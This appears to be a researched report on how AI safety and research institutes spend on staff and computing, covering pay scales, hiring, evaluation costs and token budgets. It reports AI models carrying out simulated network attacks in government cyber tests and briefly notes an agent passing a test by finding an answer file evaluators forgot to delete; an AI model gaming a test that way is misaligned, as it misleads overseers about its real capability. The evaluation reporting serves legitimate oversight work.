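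ARIA does pay for some large machines elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups can test new AI hardware in full-scale systems. A separate company, CommonAI, will run the lab, so the machines will probably not appear among ARIA's assets.

The accounts partly support the idea that research bodies spend mainly on people and leave computing to others. Staff made up 72% of the Turing's costs, excluding grants. At ARIA, staff made up 44% of costs other than research and development, and much of the rest went on rent, events and outsourced help. Neither body's balance sheet includes a large computer. Two British bodies and two Canadian agreements are too few to prove a general rule.

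### Why project grants rarely pay for permanent engineers

A project grant pays for particular work over a limited period, so it suits a researcher whose contract can end with the project but not an engineer who maintains software and computers for the whole institute.

Suppose an engineer costs £90,000 a year and three projects each pay £30,000 of that. When one project ends, the institute has to find £30,000 a year from a new grant or its core funding. With 20 such engineers, the gap would be £600,000 a year, or 3% of the Turing's core funding for 2025-26. A large institute could cover that, but a university laboratory with no core funding would probably put the engineers on short contracts and lose some of them whenever a grant ended.

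Shared equipment causes a similar problem. An institute that buys a £1 million server has to pay for it up front, then charge each project for the hours it uses. If projects use only 60% of the hours that the charges assume, the institute has to cover the other £400,000.

ARIA's funding terms leave much of the risk with the recipient. ARIA normally pays after the work is done, once it has checked the recipient's expenses, and it can end an agreement with 60 days' notice. In March 2026, it had £514.1 million of active agreements on these terms. The terms let ARIA stop weak projects quickly, which is sensible for a funder of risky research. But a recipient that hires a permanent engineer or buys a machine may still have to pay for them after the grant stops.

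The Turing's accounts are consistent with this argument. In March 2025 the institute had £5.8 million in funds restricted to particular projects, and none of its fixed assets belonged to those funds. This is weak evidence because a charity can sometimes move equipment into its general funds after meeting the funder's conditions.

Core funding does not guarantee a stable engineering team either. The last chief technology officer named in the Alan Turing Institute's accounts left in May 2025 after seven months. In September 2026 the institute advertised for a *Chief Technology Officer* to build an engineering team that would work alongside its researchers.

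Funders can solve part of the problem with grants specifically for shared equipment, as Canada's federal government is doing. They could also let institutes charge every project a standard engineering fee and pool the money. The fee would make each project more expensive, but an engineer's job would no longer depend on two or three grants.

### Should research institutes own more machines?

An institute can change direction more easily if it doesn't own large computers. During 2024-25 the Turing reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. A cluster chosen for the old projects might not have suited the new ones. The Turing writes off computer equipment over three years, so a £10 million cluster would also add £3.3 million a year in depreciation, five times its total depreciation charge for 2024-25. A national machine can serve other users when one institute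 has little work for it.

The main objection is that researchers without their own machines may choose questions to fit the computers they can get. If time on a large cluster is uncertain, a team may avoid an experiment that needs 500 accelerators for three months and study something smaller. Nobody notices the loss, because the experiment never appears in a budget or an application.

Some of the Alan Turing Institute's work involves AI systems that need little computing power, but not necessarily because the institute lacks accelerators. In spring 2025, a team spent six weeks building a language model that could run on a laptop and answered health questions about as well as the best large models of the time. The institute also supported Aardvark, an AI weather forecasting system that can run on a desktop computer. It says the reasons for this work include privacy, lower costs and use in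 countries with few computers. The government had also commissioned the language model. An institute with plenty of accelerators could choose small models for the same reasons.

Funders seem to have influenced research at the Alan Turing Institute more than computers have. In July 2025 the science secretary proposed that the institute shift its focus to defence, national security and sovereign capability, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). In 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and found that value for money was "not yet satisfactory". By 30 November reviewers had found "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

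The Turing's new mission may strengthen the case for owning some machines. For classified work, it may need a small, isolated cluster or guaranteed time on a partner's, though it could still run its largest unclassified experiments on national machines. A secure cluster would need permanent engineers with security clearance, and core funding is the most dependable way to pay them.

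## Why is it hard to turn a salary budget into staff?

An institute with secure funding for engineers still has to hire and keep them. Each hire needs an approved post, a pay band that suits the candidate, a completed recruitment process and often a security clearance. AI companies pay senior technical staff far more than public institutes do, but the best-documented departures from the UK and US safety institutes had political or personal causes, or no stated cause.

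### From an approved post to a working researcher

Each approved post has a grade, which limits the salary. In its 2027 request, NIST set a salary for each of its 34 new posts and assumed no general pay rise that year. A manager who wants to offer a candidate a third more must get approval for a higher grade or use one of the special arrangements described below.

The recruitment process can also delay hiring. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes unfilled posts at the EU AI Office, some of them in management, to slow procedures, internal paperwork and pressure to balance staff nationalities. The Office had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. It had passed that goal by July 2026, so these obstacles delayed hiring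 more than they prevented it.

Security clearance rules exclude some of the people an institute most wants to hire. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas, but the two lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an advertisement on IT Jobs Watch, asked for the middle level and a willingness to go through the highest. Another post, listed on the Effective Altruism jobs board, was open only to UK nationals. A researcher who moves from California to London may therefore be able to start at AISI but not work on its most sensitive projects.

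Hiring delays leave salary money unspent. NIST assumes it will take three months to fill its new posts. If it took nine, the posts would provide 8.5 full-time equivalents in the first year instead of 25, and about $2.5 million of the $3.7 million salary budget would be left over.

### What senior technical staff earn

*Regulating AI Agents* compares base pay for senior technical roles at several employers, including METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The table adds NIST's figures.

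| Employer | Yearly base pay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 | Official EU salary grades |
| AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 | Civil service pay bands and AISI's job advertisements |
| NIST | $143,913 to $169,279 | 2027 budget request, most technical posts |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | METR's salary offers |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 | Salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi |

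Some company roles pay more than $724,000, and the company figures exclude shares. These figures come from salary-sharing websites, so they are less reliable than the official scales. The EU figures slightly understate what the Office offers, because its staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move from abroad usually get a 16% allowance.

The EU AI Office uses one pay scale, $52,000 to $109,000, for technical, policy and legal staff. That range is competitive with AISI's pay for policy roles ($49,000 to $74,000) and legal roles ($58,000 to $101,000), but not for machine-learning engineers.

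The AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this by adding a technical allowance to the civil service base salary. Its *Expression of Interest* for researchers on AI agents lists five levels of total pay, from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total. At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, which is more than the upper figure in the table. However, top pay has not changed recently, as the 2025 advertisement on IT Jobs Watch also offered £145,000, with a lower base salary and a larger allowance.

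The allowance is also cheaper for AISI than ordinary salary, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. For a researcher on £90,000, with a base of £47,355, the full cost is

£90,000 + £13,719 + £12,750 + £10,000 = £126,469,

where the last three amounts are pension, national insurance and assumed overheads. The earlier estimate of £138,850 applied the pension contribution to the whole salary. With the lower figure, the middle estimate of AISI's staff cost in 2025-26 falls from £21.0 million to £19.6 million, or 30% of its budget.

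The Alan Turing Institute is a charity and does not use civil service grades, but it pays most researchers less than AISI does. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute (2026) offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a fixed-term research engineer in defence and national security. It offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a permanent post on language models. The second job is probably more senior, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra the institute pays for language-model skills, but it suggests that the institute will pay AISI-level salaries for a few specialists.

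### Ways round the pay limits

**Special pay scales**, such as AISI's allowance, let an institute offer higher salaries. In the US, an agency can request "critical position pay" of about $250,000, but it needs permission for each post, and the law limits the whole government to 800 such posts. Special scales can also cause resentment. At AISI's top level, a researcher with the allowance earns nearly twice as much as a colleague with the same base salary who doesn't receive it.

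**Excepted hiring** lets a US agency appoint someone without the usual open competition. This can save months, but it does not by itself raise the pay band. The appointments are often temporary or have weaker job protection, which matters to a candidate who is already giving up a company salary.

The EU AI Office gets around the limit on permanent posts mainly by hiring people on fixed terms. The drawback is that they leave on a date known in advance and take their knowledge with them. A contract agent who spends a year learning how one developer tests its models may have only five years left to use that knowledge.

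**Secondments** bring in people who keep their job elsewhere. The institute may pay all, some or none of the salary, so this can be the cheapest option. A US scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and many non-profits, but not from companies. These secondments normally last up to two years and can be extended by two more. Secondees from an AI company would have the most relevant experience, but they might have to judge their own employer's models.

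**Contractors** can charge market rates because they are not on the institute's pay scale. Suppose a specialist charges £900 a day. For 220 days that is £198,000, or 57% more than the full cost of the AISI researcher above. The break-even point is

£126,469 ÷ £900 = 141 days.

A contractor is cheaper for a three-month job, such as building a mock company network, but a poor choice for work that continues all year.

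### What a 40% pay rise does to headcount

NIST's 34 new posts cost $4,948,274 in salaries, an average of $145,537. If the average rose by 40%, to $203,752, the same budget would pay for

$4,948,274 ÷ $203,752 = 24.3 people,

which is 29% fewer. Benefits don't change the result if they rise in proportion to pay. NIST would also need special permission for many of these salaries, since the ordinary federal limit in Washington was $195,200 in 2025.

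The smaller team would have to produce 40% more per person to match the output of 34 people. Better recruits might achieve that in research, where one good idea can save months of work. They are less likely to do so in work that takes a fixed number of hours, such as briefing ministers or maintaining a secure network.

Higher pay could offset part of its cost by keeping employees longer. If new employees spend their first six months learning the job and produce nothing useful, the productive share of a stay is (stay − 6 months) ÷ stay. Longer stays alone would offset a 40% pay rise only if they increased that share by at least 40%.

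| Average stay before the rise | Productive share | Share needed | Average stay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 70% | 1 year 8 months |
| 18 months | 67% | 93% | 7.5 years |
| 2 years | 75% | 105% | Impossible |

Better retention alone can therefore justify such a rise only at institutes that people leave very quickly. If stays doubled from two years to four, the productive share of each stay would grow from 75% to 87.5%, but each person would still have to produce 20% more during the productive months to justify the rise.

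The case for higher pay is much stronger if posts are empty. An institute that can fill only 24 of its 34 posts at the old salary can pay those 24 people 40% more without losing any staff, though it can no longer spend the leftover salary money elsewhere. NIST's AI program used 83% as many full-time equivalents as it had posts in 2025. At that rate, 34 posts would provide about 28 people, and the smaller, better-paid team would need to produce only 16% more per person to match them.

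Raising pay by 40% for only the ten posts that are hardest to fill would cost as much as four average salaries, leaving 30 posts instead of 24. A 40% rise would also help some institutes more than others. It would lift the top of the EU range to about $153,000, which is well within AISI's range. AISI's top salary would rise to about $270,000, still in the lower part of the range for AI companies.

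### Who left, and why

The US center lost two directors in 2026, and pay does not explain the first departure. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites Washington Post sources who said that Collin Burns lost the job in April because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the Trump administration was in dispute. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that no one had given a reason, so his departure is not evidence about pay or politics.

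In October the administration was planning to move three more senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. Higher salaries would not have prevented the move. Although the officials would still work for the government, the center is so small that it would find them hard to replace.

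The federal hiring freeze that began in January 2025 is a more likely cause of NIST's vacancies than competition from AI companies. In 2025 the ratio of full-time equivalents to posts was 83% in AI, quantum research and biotechnology, and across NIST's whole laboratory account. If competition from AI companies were the main problem, the AI program should have had a lower ratio than the others. However, the ratios may be equal because NIST spread its total staffing across programs by a formula.

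AISI has changed leaders too, mostly without losing them to industry. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over from the institute's head, Oliver Ilott, as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Ilott later became director general of the government's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). By November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

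Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI), announced plans to move back to California for family reasons and start a non-profit there. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called AISI "my favourite job to date" and wrote that friction with the rest of government had eased over time. Farewell letters tend to be polite, but a move to a non-profit fits the stated reason better than a search for a higher salary would. In October, AISI was still inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. At least four of the eight listings on its jobs board were such invitations, which makes it hard to count real vacancies.

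The Alan Turing Institute also came under political pressure. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September 2025 that she would step down, after the government pressed the institute to concentrate on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). The following summer the institute was also looking for a chief scientific officer. Reorganisation can slow an institute down even if nobody leaves. When the government disbanded AISI's parent department, Computer Weekly reported, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a change takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI".

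Pay could still be important. Looking only at departures misses the people who saw the salary and never applied, and senior officials' moves get far more attention than those of the engineers who run the tests. Low pay probably does more harm to recruitment, especially in Brussels, while political instability does more harm among the US center's leaders.

### What happens when there are too few people

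A center that is short of staff first loses the ability to develop new tests, because specialists have to design them. If the five evaluation scientists in NIST's request covered four subjects, such as hacking and biology, three subjects would have only one specialist each. One resignation could stop new work in a subject for months, while the center kept running old tests that no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

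Reading the results takes even more time. Staff need to read the transcripts, which record what an agent did during a test, because the score alone can mislead. The agent may have failed because a tool crashed, or succeeded by finding the answer in a file that the evaluators forgot to delete. The earlier hypothetical test, with 200 tasks and 10 attempts at each, produces 2,000 transcripts. If reading the important parts of each takes half an hour, one test takes 1,000 hours. Eighty such tests a year would take 80,000 hours, or about 50 people working 1,600 hours each. A 5% sample would need only two or three people but could easily miss a rare and serious failure. Other AI models can do some of this reading, but staff have to check their judgements.

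The same shortage appears in ordinary government work. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to have a person check the department's AI systems (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department doesn't test leading models, so this is only an analogy, but evaluators face a similar problem when AI systems produce more output than evaluators can review.

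Machines also stand idle when nobody has time to prepare experiments or fix broken ones. If the invented institute used only 40% of its 1 million free GPU-hours, the unused time would be worth $1.2 million at $2 an hour, the cost of six of its staff. Another engineer at $200,000 who raised use to 60% would put $400,000 more computing to work, but that would justify the salary only if the extra experiments were worth running.

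## How much computing does safety work need?

AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at one of its narrow cyber tasks, and $168 for a typical successful attack on its hardest simulated network. Running such tests on every leading model in several subjects would cost about $400,000 a year, or nearly $4 million if evaluators raised the token budgets tenfold. AISI could afford the larger amount, but that would be more than a third of the US center's budget. Some research on how models work costs far more per experiment, while trials with human participants need hardly any computing.

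### What each kind of work uses

Institutes that test a model through an interface pay by the token instead of paying for accelerators. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models. It estimates the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The choice of model can therefore affect the bill more than a tenfold change in the token budget would.

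**Studying a model's internals** requires access to its weights, so AISI's Model Transparency team uses downloadable models for some of its work. In an unusually large project of this kind, *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 small networks to split the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into separate features. This took about 15% of the computing Google used to train the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2.

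A standard rule of thumb for converting such figures into GPU-hours is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. An accelerator like those in Isambard-AI has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 15% to 35% of that speed, the range used earlier, *Gemma Scope* needed the equivalent of roughly 51,000 to 120,000 GPU-hours. Other researchers can download the results free, so most work on models' internals needs much less computing.

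**Training models for experiments** lets researchers change one ingredient and see what happens. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at AISI, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model read about 550 billion tokens, so training it took

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion = 2.3 × 10²² operations,

or 18,000 to 42,000 GPU-hours. The whole of Isambard-AI could do that in three to eight hours. The experiment also needs an unfiltered model for comparison, and usually several variants, so the total is a multiple of this figure.

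Fine-tuning takes far less computing because it uses much less text. The same researchers tried to teach their filtered models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens. By the same rule, one such attempt takes 10 to 23 GPU-hours, so a single machine can finish it overnight.

The main cost of **trials with human participants** is paying the participants. In a 2025 trial by METR, an evaluation organisation, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. METR paid them $150 an hour and the tasks took about two hours each, so their pay came to roughly $74,000. The main AI tool cost about $20 a month per person.

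| Kind of work | Example | Computing | Price at $2 per GPU-hour, or as charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | One attempt at a simulated network | 100 million tokens | $85 |
| Studying internals | *Gemma Scope* | 51,000 to 120,000 GPU-hours | $102,000 to $240,000 |
| Fine-tuning | One attempt to restore removed knowledge | 10 to 23 GPU-hours | $20 to $46 |
| Training for experiments | One *Deep Ignorance* model | 18,000 to 42,000 GPU-hours | $36,000 to $84,000 |
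| Human trial | METR's programmers | 16 subscriptions | About $320 a month |

### AISI's evidence on token budgets

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. Its 96 narrow tasks are mostly puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which the model must carry out a long attack by itself.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run with the security company Irregular, in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate,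 so each further gain required twice as many tokens as the last.

AISI used these larger budgets in April to test Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model. With 50 million tokens, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. AISI also gave it 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

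A larger budget does not help with every kind of test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five public benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The model could try again in both, but it learned whether its answer was right in only one. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget evaluators commonly used.

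| Benchmark | Subject | Common budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

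The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already used large budgets. AISI's July briefing reported a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but measured it from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. Extra tokens were more clearly wasted on HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000. On the narrow cyber tasks, by contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

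The July briefing, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explained why a low token limit is particularly misleading for long tasks. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

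The token limit also affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving. AISI estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite would take an expert about 12 hours. But AISI found that the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A government relying on the cheaper tests would therefore have underestimated both the risk and how fast it was growing.

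### A cheap attack on an expensive network

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is much better defended than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

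Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. If the medians are close to the averages, the successful attempts cost about

12 × $168 + 11 × $429 = $6,735.

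The network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The full cost of an AISI researcher was estimated earlier at £126,469 a year, so five months of one person's work costs about $70,000, ten times as much as those attempts. A team of five would cost about $350,000, not including SpecterOps' fee.

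Much of that work requires security experts. They set up defences like those of a real company, then look for accidental weaknesses that would make the test too easy. Even so, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Staff also keep the network running during attempts that can last for days, and work out from the records how the model got in. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve attempts of 15.4 hours each would take nearly eight days if run one after another, so AISI probably had to run several copies of the network at once.

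A range that took months to build can also become obsolete quickly. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. AISI can still use it to compare strong models by cost and speed, and plans to test other companies' models. But the success rate has already reached 100%, so AISI will need a harder range to measure improvement in the next generation of models.

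### The cost of a testing campaign

The cost of a campaign is

models × tasks × repetitions × cost per attempt.

Most of the inputs come from AISI's own figures. AISI runs 5 attempts at each of its 96 narrow tasks and 10 at each range. The average cost was about $10 for a narrow task with a 50-million-token limit, and $85 for a 100-million-token attempt at a range with Claude Opus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years, or about 15 a year.

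The table's figures are for two ranges, the number AISI had in spring 2026. The last row is based on the assumption that tests in three other subjects, such as chemistry, cost as much as the cyber tests. The final column is based on the assumption that raising the token limit tenfold makes each attempt cost ten times as much.

| | AISI's token limits | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks: 96 × 5 × $10 | $4,800 | $48,000 |
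| Ranges: 2 × 10 × $85 | $1,700 | $17,000 |
| One model | $6,500 | $65,000 |
| 15 models | $97,500 | $975,000 |
| 15 models in four subjects | $390,000 | $3,900,000 |

The smaller total is less than 1% of AISI's planned £60 million a year, and the larger is about 5%. The larger campaign would take 39% of the US center's budget of about $10 million, far more than the 8% that the Institute for Progress assumed for compute. Developers may provide the tokens free, which would reduce either bill.

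Many attempts succeed early and would cost no more under a higher limit, but this may save less than it seems to. Suppose 80% of attempts at narrow tasks end early at $2.50 each, and 20% reach the limit at $40 each. The average is then $10, as AISI reported. If the attempts that reached the limit now use ten times as many tokens, the average becomes

80% × $2.50 + 20% × $400 = $82,

which is still more than eight times higher. The model's failures account for nearly all of the cost. Some of the longer attempts would succeed before reaching the new limit, so the true increase would be smaller.

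Research on testing methods can cost more than testing a new model. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, six models made ten attempts at each of the 398 tasks in five public benchmarks, or 23,880 attempts. At $10 per attempt, that would cost about $239,000, though the actual cost was probably lower because many of the tasks were short questions.

### What too little compute does

An institute that is short of compute can run each test fewer times, so its results are less certain. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60% for its true success rate. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%, but at $85 an attempt the cost would rise from $850 to $8,500.

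AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could easily explain a difference between 3 and 6 out of 10, but the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, which is more convincing evidence that the later version was stronger.

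A test with few attempts can easily miss rare successes. If a model can carry out an attack 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail. With fifty attempts, that chance falls to 8%. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, so a report that the model "failed every time" would be dangerously reassuring.

Lowering the token limit instead can be worse. For $850, the institute could make 10 attempts at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens each, or 100 attempts with 10 million. The second option gives ten times as many results, but none of the models AISI had tested by July would finish in any of those attempts. Low limits are still useful for finding out what someone with little money could do with the model.

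On other tests, many short attempts work better. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and some of the newest models did worse. An institute therefore has to spend some of its compute finding out how best to use the rest.

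MLex reported AISI's warning that results from tests run with little computing could distort decisions about whether to release a model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a partial remedy, free software that ends a series of attempts once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned attempts without affecting the scores. The savings would probably be smaller in AISI's cyber tests, which make only five attempts per task. The software also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so it saves less in tests for rare dangers.

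### Is compute the first thing to run out?

Many institutes will run short of good tests or access to models before they run short of compute. AISI's narrow suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always completed five. AISI keeps that low limit for its long-term trend because, if it spent more on tokens, the models would succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can handle.

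AISI had started building harder tests well before these results. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a move from adapting public puzzles to building custom networks, because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included realistic defences. Such work needs specialists, and experts also have to attempt the tasks so that AISI knows how long they take a person. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

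Access to models can be an even firmer limit than computing. A bigger budget won't get an institute a model that the developer withholds, or time for a two-week test if the model arrives four days before release. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governments struggle to provide both the expertise and the costly investment needed to oversee AI agents, so extra computing would solve only part of the problem.

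This counterargument is convincing for most current testing, but it will weaken as tasks get longer. Suppose an institute builds 100 tasks that each take an expert a week, and each attempt uses 1 billion tokens. At the Claude Opus price of $85 per 100 million tokens, an attempt costs $850, and five attempts at every task cost $425,000 per model. Testing 15 models a year would cost $6.4 million. Having three experts each spend 40 hours on every task, at $100 an hour, would cost $1.2 million, but the institute would pay that only once, while it would have to pay for tokens again for every new model.

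## What mix of people and computing produces the most research?

A budget produces the most research when an extra dollar would add the same amount whether spent on staff or computing. Economists can turn that rule into a formula for the best split, which depends on how readily computing can replace researchers. Nobody has yet measured this reliably for AI research. The main attempt gave opposite results under two definitions of the computing that research needs.

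### A formula for the best split

A production function is an equation that relates output to inputs. Here the inputs are labour L, at w per person, and compute K, at r per GPU-hour. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the best ratio of compute to labour rises by about s%. When s is zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Economists call the inputs complements when s is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

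The standard equation with a constant s is

research = [a × L^p + (1 − a) × K^p]^(1/p), where p = (s − 1)/s

and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. (When s is exactly 1, the equation becomes L^a × K^(1 − a).)

In this equation, one more GPU-hour adds ((1 − a)/a) × (L/K)^(1/s) times as much research as one more person. At the best mix this equals r/w, because otherwise the institute could gain by moving money to the input that adds more per dollar. Rearranging gives

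K/L = ((1 − a)/a)^s × (w/r)^s,

and multiplying both sides by r/w gives the best ratio of spending:

rK/(wL) = ((1 − a)/a)^s × (w/r)^(s − 1).

Suppose an institute spends $5 million on staff and $5 million on compute, which is the best split at current prices, and then the price of compute halves. The ratio w/r doubles, so the best ratio of compute spending to staff spending changes by a factor of 2^(s − 1). If s is 0.5, that factor is 0.71, and compute's best share of the budget falls to 0.71 ÷ 1.71 = 41%. The institute still gets 66% more computing, and it hires 17% more people. If s is 2, the factor is 2, and compute's best share rises to 67%. The institute then buys 2.7 times as much computing and cuts a third of its staff.

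A manager who doesn't know s could therefore move money in the wrong direction. This table shows how much extra research the cheaper compute allows under three splits of the same $10 million.

| Compute's share of the budget | Extra research if s = 0.5 | Extra research if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 37% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 46% |
| 67% | 7% | 50% |

Leaving the split at 50% gives up little in either case, but cutting staff when machines can't replace them loses the institute most of the benefit of cheaper compute. An institute that doesn't know s therefore has good reason to leave its split alone after one such price change, but not indefinitely. After three halvings, equal spending would produce about 19% less research than the best split, whether s is 0.5 or 2.

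By the same formula, a 40% pay rise for all staff, like the one considered earlier, would lower the best share for compute from 50% to 46% if s is 0.5, or raise it to 58% if s is 2.

### Attempts to measure s

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of s for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. The formula for K/L becomes a straight line with slope s when written in logarithms, so they estimated s by comparing each company's computing per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated slope was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

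Their second version accounts for the growth of AI models. An experiment that was informative for a small model in 2018 may reveal little about a leading model in 2024, so researchers need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the leading models. They estimated s at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

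They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | s, using the amount of compute | s, using the number of large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Google DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

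Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. At that value, compute's best share would fall slightly when its price fell, although the margin of error includes values just above 1. In the $10 million example, compute's best share would be 75% with an s of 2.58 and 33% with an s of zero.

The data are also weak. Headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary-sharing websites. The biggest problem is research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year, mentioned earlier, implies more than nine times as much. The two ratios may be based on different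 definitions of training, but the gap shows how uncertain this input is.

An error in the ratio would affect the slope in the first version only if the ratio changed over the decade. The second version is more vulnerable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

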